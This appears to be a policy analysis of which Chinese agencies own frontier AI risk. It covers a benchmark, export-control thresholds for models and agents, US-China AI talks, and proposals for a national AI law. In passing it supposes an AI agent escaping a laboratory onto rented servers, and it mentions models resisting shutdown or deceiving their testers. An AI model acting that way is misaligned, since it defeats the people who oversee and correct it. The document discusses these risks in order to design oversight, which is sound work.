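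Sheehan describes MIIT's role in AI policy as technical support for the CAC's rules, and the benchmark fits that description. The benchmark overlaps more with work inside MIIT, whose think tank CAICT already runs voluntary safety tests and offers certificates.

For frontier risk, whether the two bodies duplicate or divide the work matters less than what both leave out. The six dimensions do not include hacking ability, help with weapons or self-replication. The benchmark will try jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards), but these measure how easily a user can get through, not how much damage the model could then do. "Value alignment" might include honesty towards evaluators, although in a Chinese compliance test it could just as well mean political values.

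The benchmark therefore gives the CAC view some support on ordinary compliance, where another ministry's institute seems to be working from the CAC's list, but none on severe risks. The institute is recruiting partners, and the reported plan neither orders developers to do anything nor sets consequences for models that score badly.

### The response to models that can hack

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic, on national security grounds, to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the department later lifted the restrictions. Chinese officials had to consider how to defend Chinese networks against anyone who used such models, and what would happen once Chinese models became as good at hacking.

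Several bodies already shared responsibility for cyber defence. The CAC coordinates emergency planning and issues warnings, the police pursue attackers, and regulators in fields such as energy supervise networks in their own sectors. In August the police ministry issued the inspection rules that let officers try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses. In September TC260 described agents that plan and carry out attacks nobody ordered. MIIT had made a more general contribution by joining the CAC and the NDRC in signing the May guidelines on agents.

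It is hard to tell how much the American models prompted any of this. The police were also replacing rules from 2018, and TC260 has published a version of its framework every September since 2024. The agencies have good reasons to keep quiet about repairs to banks and power grids, so the published documents probably show only part of the response.

The most senior public call for better coordination came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine that the CAC publishes. Chen wrote that AI makes it easier and faster to find flaws in computer systems and write malicious software, and that some countries and organisations can already use it for sophisticated attacks. The article also covered political rumours, espionage and data leaks. Chen asked for closer cooperation between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and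 faster lawmaking on AI research, development and use. China Daily's account does not mention which department would run the platform.

Chinese models with the same skills are a harder problem. No published rule requires an agency to measure a model's hacking ability before a company uses or releases it. The closest measure was the Commerce Ministry's October plan to control exports of AI hacking technology, which the ministry justified on security rather than trade grounds. Xinhua reported that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger China and the rest of humanity if non-state groups obtained it.

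An export ban applies only at the border. It would not stop a criminal in China from using a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital, or a foreign attacker from using an American model. Several agencies acted on AI hacking, some with real powers, but no agency was responsible for determining how dangerous a Chinese model is within China. This is good evidence that nobody owns the risk.

### A frontier model defined for export control

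In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and MOST proposed adding 12 solar power technologies and five in biomedicine to the export control catalogue, along with the 23 AI technologies. The public could comment until 15 November.

The ministries put the thresholds in an annex. The table follows the summary in the Chinese magazine 南风窗 by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

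| Technology | Proposed control | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; ability among the world's top ten |
| Models that provide services after training on China's "important data" | Restricted | Any size |
| Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Any size |
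| Agents that plan for themselves | Restricted | Splits a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the split and 90% of steps successful |
| Groups of agents | Restricted | At least 60 working at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
| Agents that use tools | Restricted | At least 200 outside tools, choosing correctly 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when combining three or more |
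| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The performance levels set for agents |

Floating-point operations are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and parameters are a model's weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold above which American developers had to report to the government, including on their safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

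The tests for size and computing power would apply to different models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a short piece of text), multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 5×10¹⁰ × 3×10¹³, or 9×10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size. A model with 500 billion parameters, a quarter as many, that uses all of them and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2×10²⁶ operations and would be restricted because of its computing power.

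By 荣's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, so it would qualify only through its ranking. The ranking test is the least settled of the three tests because someone would have to choose which ranking to use.

#### Who wrote it and why

The Commerce Ministry led the preparation. It had been asking AI and chip companies how to stop Western firms from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the NDRC also took part and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft was near the lighter end of that range.

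荣 traces much of the urgency to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for US$2–2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation. The NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was over. The state acted quickly and across ministries, but its concern was losing a valuable company rather than anything dangerous the agent might do.

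The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson listed safety first among the reasons for the AI entries, and said the aim was to keep AI under human control at all times. The entries on malicious code suggest that the concern for safety was sincere. Still, most of the draft makes better sense as a way to keep advanced technology in China, since it lists AI alongside solar cells and gene therapy. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That is reasonable for trade but would be a mistake for safety, because a model that can break into power grids remains dangerous after a better one appears.

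The draft's treatment of open models also suggests that it was not written mainly to prevent catastrophe, since such a rule would probably have been stricter about open weights. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so 荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to escape any real restriction. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so it would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's own machines. Yet nobody can recall open weights from the internet, while the developer of a closed model can usually watch how customers use it and cut them off.

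The companies also helped set the thresholds. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's commentary account 玉渊谭天, two lawyers who joined the consultations said that officials had adjusted some of the technical criteria over several months as the industry advanced, and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. That probably made the thresholds more workable, but nobody in the article describes checking them against what a model could do in an attack.

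#### What follows from defining it this way

None of China's main binding rules on AI had previously defined a frontier model. If the ministries adopt these thresholds, the first such definition in Chinese law will serve export control, and the Commerce Ministry and MOST will maintain it. The CAC and MIIT did not sign the announcement, although the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted the authorities for the industries concerned.

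This could still help safety, because other agencies can borrow a legal definition once it exists, much as the CAC reused its algorithm registry for chatbots. TC260 could require a hacking test for every model above 10²⁶ operations, which would remove the need to choose a few models from more than a thousand filings. The agent thresholds might be even more useful, because they measure how much a system can do without a person. Twenty steps is a low threshold for a modern coding agent, but a regulator could raise it.

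Officials may come to rely too heavily on the export list. A company can cross every threshold and never register anything if it uses the model only on its own computers, because nothing has left the country. Even companies that do register don't have to report a failed shutdown test.

The two ministries wrote in the announcement that they were acting "upon approval" (经批准), without saying whose. This is weak evidence of a decision from above, because the phrase is common in Chinese official notices. Somebody senior probably agreed that the largest models were worth controlling, but it is unclear whether that person was concerned about loss of control or about Meta.

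### From the foreign ministry to the trade talks

China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The second attempt began with the May 2026 summit and looks quite different in its leadership.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | The eighth round of trade talks |
| Chinese lead | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
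| American lead | A senior National Security Council director and the State Department's acting technology envoy | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Other participants named | For China: MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission | For the United States: Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |

Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society called the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing, since the generalist diplomats and security officials who ran the channel had little technical knowledge of frontier models and no authority over them.

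The new talks carry more political weight. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo and runs the office of the Party commission on economic affairs. On 20 September 2026 he met Bessent and Greer in New York, and the two sides also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. During Xi's state visit a few days later, the governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

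On the third view, a senior Party figure would act above the ministries, and He Lifeng's role in the talks fits that view better than any other event in 2026. But his role also has a more ordinary explanation. Sheehan pointed out before the talks that He Lifeng was the natural counterpart once Washington had chosen Bessent, because the two already negotiated on trade. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance with little connection to AI policy, had reportedly helped to arrange the dialogue for the same reason. If Washington had sent its national security adviser, Beijing might well have chosen someone else. He Lifeng's role is therefore better evidence of who can speak for China than of who oversees its AI models.

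Putting AI into trade talks also affects what the two sides are likely to discuss. Asia Society argued that where the governments placed the dialogue would show how each understood the problem. A trade team can discuss chips, tariffs and market access, but it will need help from the CAC or the evaluation institutes to discuss whether a model can deceive its testers. The brief Chinese account of the New York meeting lists no one from either.

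The foreign ministry is still involved in AI policy. Its arms control department coordinates that policy within the ministry, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue "and other channels". Guo was answering a question about global governance and repeated China's usual position that the United Nations should be the main forum.

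The incident channel could force a clearer choice of which body acts. Suppose American officials used it to warn that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in California and was running on rented servers in Guizhou. Someone in Beijing would have to judge within hours whether the warning was true, find the servers and shut them down. CNCERT could look for the traffic, MIIT could press the telecoms companies and the police could enter the building. Xinhua's announcement did not name the office that would receive the warning or the one that would give the orders.

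## Proposals for a national AI law and a single AI authority

A national AI law could name the office that must act when a model escapes. Chinese officials have been promising some form of AI law since 2023. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, AsiaOne reported. In early December China still had no such law, and officials had not said which body it would put in charge.

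### Three years on the agenda

The State Council's 2023 work plan included preparing a draft AI law for the legislature to review, according to Caixin Global (2023). Sheehan expected that summer that China would keep issuing narrow rules and then pass a "capstone" law. The legislature's five-year plan left room for bills on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", but NPC Observer (2023) pointed out that the plan did not commit the legislature to considering any.

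In 2024 the State Council again planned to submit a draft law, according to the National Law Review, but the legislature's plan scheduled 39 other bills for review and asked only for research on AI (NPC Observer, 2024). By the end of that year MOST was leading the drafting and had a "framework draft", according to a legislative committee report summarised in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2025). The choice of drafter may affect which agency owns AI risk. The CAC's Party office, for example, was a principal drafter of the Cybersecurity Law, which made the CAC the coordinator.

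The project then lost momentum. In March 2025 the legislature promised only to intensify its research, China Daily reported. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes a shift from a standalone law towards using existing laws. In October 2025 lawmakers added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the AI law in the committee reports for 2025.

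The State Council's plan, published in May 2026, called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But the legislature's plan for 2026 listed AI among its preparatory projects, behind 34 bills scheduled for review. It told the relevant departments to research and draft legislation, with a review to follow if circumstances allowed.

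On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-tech department, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature's Standing Committee ended its session without adopting an AI law. It adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

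MOST was in charge of the drafting in 2024, but two of the firmest promises in 2026 came from the NDRC. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, also promised in July to speed up the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). This fits the NDRC's reported role as coordinator of AI policy, but it doesn't show that the NDRC has taken over the drafting, since the justice ministry has made similar promises.

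### What a law could do that the CAC's rules cannot

The CAC's AI rules are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the legislature and regulations issued by the State Council. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a department cannot create a licence through its own rules. The CAC therefore calls its pre-launch check a filing, although it works much like a licence. The State Council also limits the fines that departments can set, which probably explains why the fines in the AI companion measures are so small.

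A law could require a licence for the most capable models, even for internal use, and set fines large enough to matter to a big developer. It could also assign a duty to a named body, so that officials who neglected that duty could be disciplined.

However, the leadership doesn't need an AI law to put an agency in charge of frontier AI risk. The State Council put the CAC in charge of online content with a one-sentence notice in 2014, and the Party has moved responsibilities between agencies through its reform plans. Slow lawmaking therefore can't fully explain why no agency has the job. Even if lawmakers named the agency in a law, the Party would make the choice, since the legislature's 2026 plan requires them to refer major legislative questions to the Party centre.

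### Why officials have waited

In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), defends the slow approach, in which China would regulate particular uses of AI first and write a unified law when the conditions are right. Zhi argues that industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them might contain little except vague principles. Before writing one, Zhi says, lawmakers need to understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how well the current rules work.

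This is a reasonable argument for medical software or driverless cars, where regulators can learn from small failures. It is weaker for loss of control, because the first serious failure might be the one the law was supposed to prevent. Narrow rules also tend to follow the boundaries between ministries. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) warns that when each department legislates for its own field, risks that cross fields can fall into a "governance gap". But it also reports a preliminary consensus among scholars against writing one all-embracing law in a single step.

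Lawmakers have also not agreed on what the law is for. In 2023, a group of delegates to the legislature proposed a law covering safety, ethics and privacy. The responsible committee replied that State Council agencies were studying questions such as privacy and liability for harm, according to *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023* (Changhao, 2024). A 2024 proposal focused on protecting state secrets and stopping espionage. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told 环球时报 (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and had to balance regulation with support.

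Other institutions are addressing some everyday harms. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on disputes over AI face-swapping and voice cloning, according to an article translated by Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The guidance helps fraud victims and reduces the pressure for a new law, but it does not address the risk from a dangerous model in a laboratory.

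Rivalry between agencies is probably another reason, since any law that named a lead authority would create winners and losers among the CAC, MIIT, MOST and the NDRC. This is an inference from how these agencies have behaved before, because no public record shows them fighting over the AI law.

### Two drafts by scholars

Chinese legal scholars have drafted complete AI laws. These drafts have no official force, but they show what making one body responsible for frontier AI risk might involve.

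A CASS team led by Zhou Hui published *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* in August 2023. It proposed a national AI office to oversee the development and management of AI. The office would keep a "negative list" of higher-risk AI products and services, and a company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on it. Those outside the list would need only a filing. The draft would also require developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a social responsibility report every year.

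For frontier risk, the most important part of that proposal is that its permits cover development. Unlike the CAC's filing, a development permit could apply to a model before its own engineers used it, provided the model was on the list. The proposal based the list on an AI product's importance and the damage its misuse could do, so the office would still have had to decide whether general hacking skill qualified a model for the list.

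Scholars from several institutions published the second draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Law* (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars), in March 2024. One of them, Zhang Linghan, also helped draft the filing standard. The draft law refers to a competent AI department under the State Council but does not specify which agency that would be. It has a category of "critical AI" with heavier duties, such as regular risk assessments, instead of a negative list with permits. The category includes foundation models above a certain scale, but the draft does not set a numerical threshold.

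| | CASS model law, version 1.0 | Scholars' draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | A new national AI office | A State Council department, not named |
| Large general models | Outside supervision and annual reports for foundation models | Extra duties for foundation models above a certain scale |
| Control before use | Permits for items on a negative list, filing for the rest | Heavier duties for critical AI, with no negative list |

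The CASS draft assigns responsibility more clearly because it gives the job to one body, while the 2024 draft better identifies the models that matter because its criteria include scale as well as use. Neither draft makes loss of control its authority's central task, so an authority created under a law that closely followed either one could still spend most of its time on copyright and fraud.

In October 2026 four institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, published another expert draft of an AI law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), it covers issues such as training on illustrators' work without permission, liability for a chatbot's mistakes, and how victims of face-swapped videos can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A permit for frontier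 models would add to the checks that a developer reading the draft would expect it to reduce.

### A new national AI office

The CASS proposal offers the clearest solution to the division of responsibility among several agencies. One office would issue permits, employ the people who test models, and be accountable for the outcome. It could absorb evaluators from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would put expertise and authority in the same body for the first time. It would also have neither the CAC's history as a censor nor MIIT's duty to help industry grow.

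Every existing agency would have a reason to resist a single AI authority. If the leadership put the authority under the NDRC, as it did with the National Data Administration, it could become another development agency with a safety department. An independent authority with little rank might struggle against the older ministries, as the early CAC did.

Industry would object to permits for research. A company that trains new versions every few weeks could lose months if it had to wait for approval each time. The office could reduce these delays by requiring permits only for a handful of models, such as those above the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the Commerce Ministry's draft export list. The delays would then fall on China's strongest developers, the companies the government most wants to succeed.

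### The CAC with a frontier duty

The argument for confirming the CAC as the lead regulator is mostly about speed. The registry, provincial offices and standards committee already exist, and companies know how to deal with them. Hogue-Spears's case for building on the filing system applies here. Zhi supports part of this approach, proposing that algorithm filing and security assessments move from departmental rules into higher-level law. Zhi does not say that the CAC should be responsible for frontier risk, but the CAC runs most of these procedures and would probably gain from the change.

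Naming the CAC as lead regulator would change little unless the law also added a duty. A useful article might require the CAC to have every model above a set threshold tested for hacking ability, help with weapons and resistance to shutdown before the developer used it internally. The article would also have to let the CAC stop a model that failed, and require developers to report dangerous behaviour during training.

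The strongest objection to making the CAC the single AI authority is that content control would crowd out technical safety. The filing standard already focuses on content, and a CAC official will be criticized the same day for letting through a politically embarrassing chatbot but may never be criticized for skipping a shutdown test. The law could reduce this problem by giving frontier testing its own budget and a separate head within the CAC. MIIT and MOST might object more to the CAC entering research laboratories, which it has mostly left alone so far.

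### A coordinating commission

The third design would leave the ministries' powers as they are and put a commission above them, chaired by a senior leader and staffed by a small office. The agencies would give up the least under this design, so it would be the easiest to agree on. It also suits risks that cross fields, because no single regulator could handle an AI-designed pathogen and an attack on the power grid equally well. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, told Legal Daily that the law should set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a law could make a commission work much better than China's current informal coordination, though Dai did not endorse a commission.

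Food safety is a discouraging precedent for relying on a coordinating commission, which can get ministries to talk to each other but still needs an agency to carry out inspections. China divided food supervision among several agencies, and in 2008 milk contaminated with melamine made about 300,000 children ill. The State Council set up a food safety commission in 2010 to coordinate the agencies, but three years later China merged much of their work into a single regulator.

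The commission's main weakness is that it would blur accountability. If a model escaped after the commission had discussed it, each ministry could say the decision was collective. The chair would also be a senior politician, whom few people in China could publicly blame.

### The designs against the five conditions

| Condition | New AI office | CAC with a frontier duty | Coordinating commission |
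|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Clear, if the law lists frontier risk among its tasks | Clear, if the law adds it to the CAC's content work | To coordinate, while the risk itself stays divided |
| Skill | The office must build it or take it from existing institutes | Partly there, through TC260, CNCERT and outside experts | Borrowed from the ministries |
| Access | Early, if development needs a permit | At launch, unless the law extends it to internal use | Whatever the ministries report |
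| Power to stop a model | Refusing or withdrawing a permit | Strong for public services, new for laboratories | Depends on the chair's rank and the ministries' powers |
| Accountability | One body to blame | One body, though its superiors may care more about content | Weak |

On paper, the new office meets the conditions best, but it is the hardest to set up and might be less capable in its first year or two than the CAC is today. The CAC with a frontier duty could meet most of the conditions sooner, but only if the law applied to models before launch and protected the technical work from the censors' priorities. The commission fails the accountability condition and does not obviously meet any of the others, though it would be useful in an emergency and could exist alongside either of the other two bodies.

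### What officials have endorsed

Officials have endorsed a comprehensive law, but none of the three designs. In November Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life of an AI system. Jiang Yi called in July for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, much as Xi had done at the Shanghai conference two weeks earlier. An owner of frontier risk would do these jobs, but neither official said who would do them. Neither promised a national AI office, a negative list or permits for frontier models.

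The project's official name, legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, suggests that promoting the industry will be at least as important as controlling it. The most likely template for the law's clause on authority is the one in the Cybersecurity Law, which names a coordinator and leaves the other departments to act within their existing duties. If the drafters copy that clause, China could have a national AI law and a lead agency without requiring anyone to find out whether a model resists being shut down.
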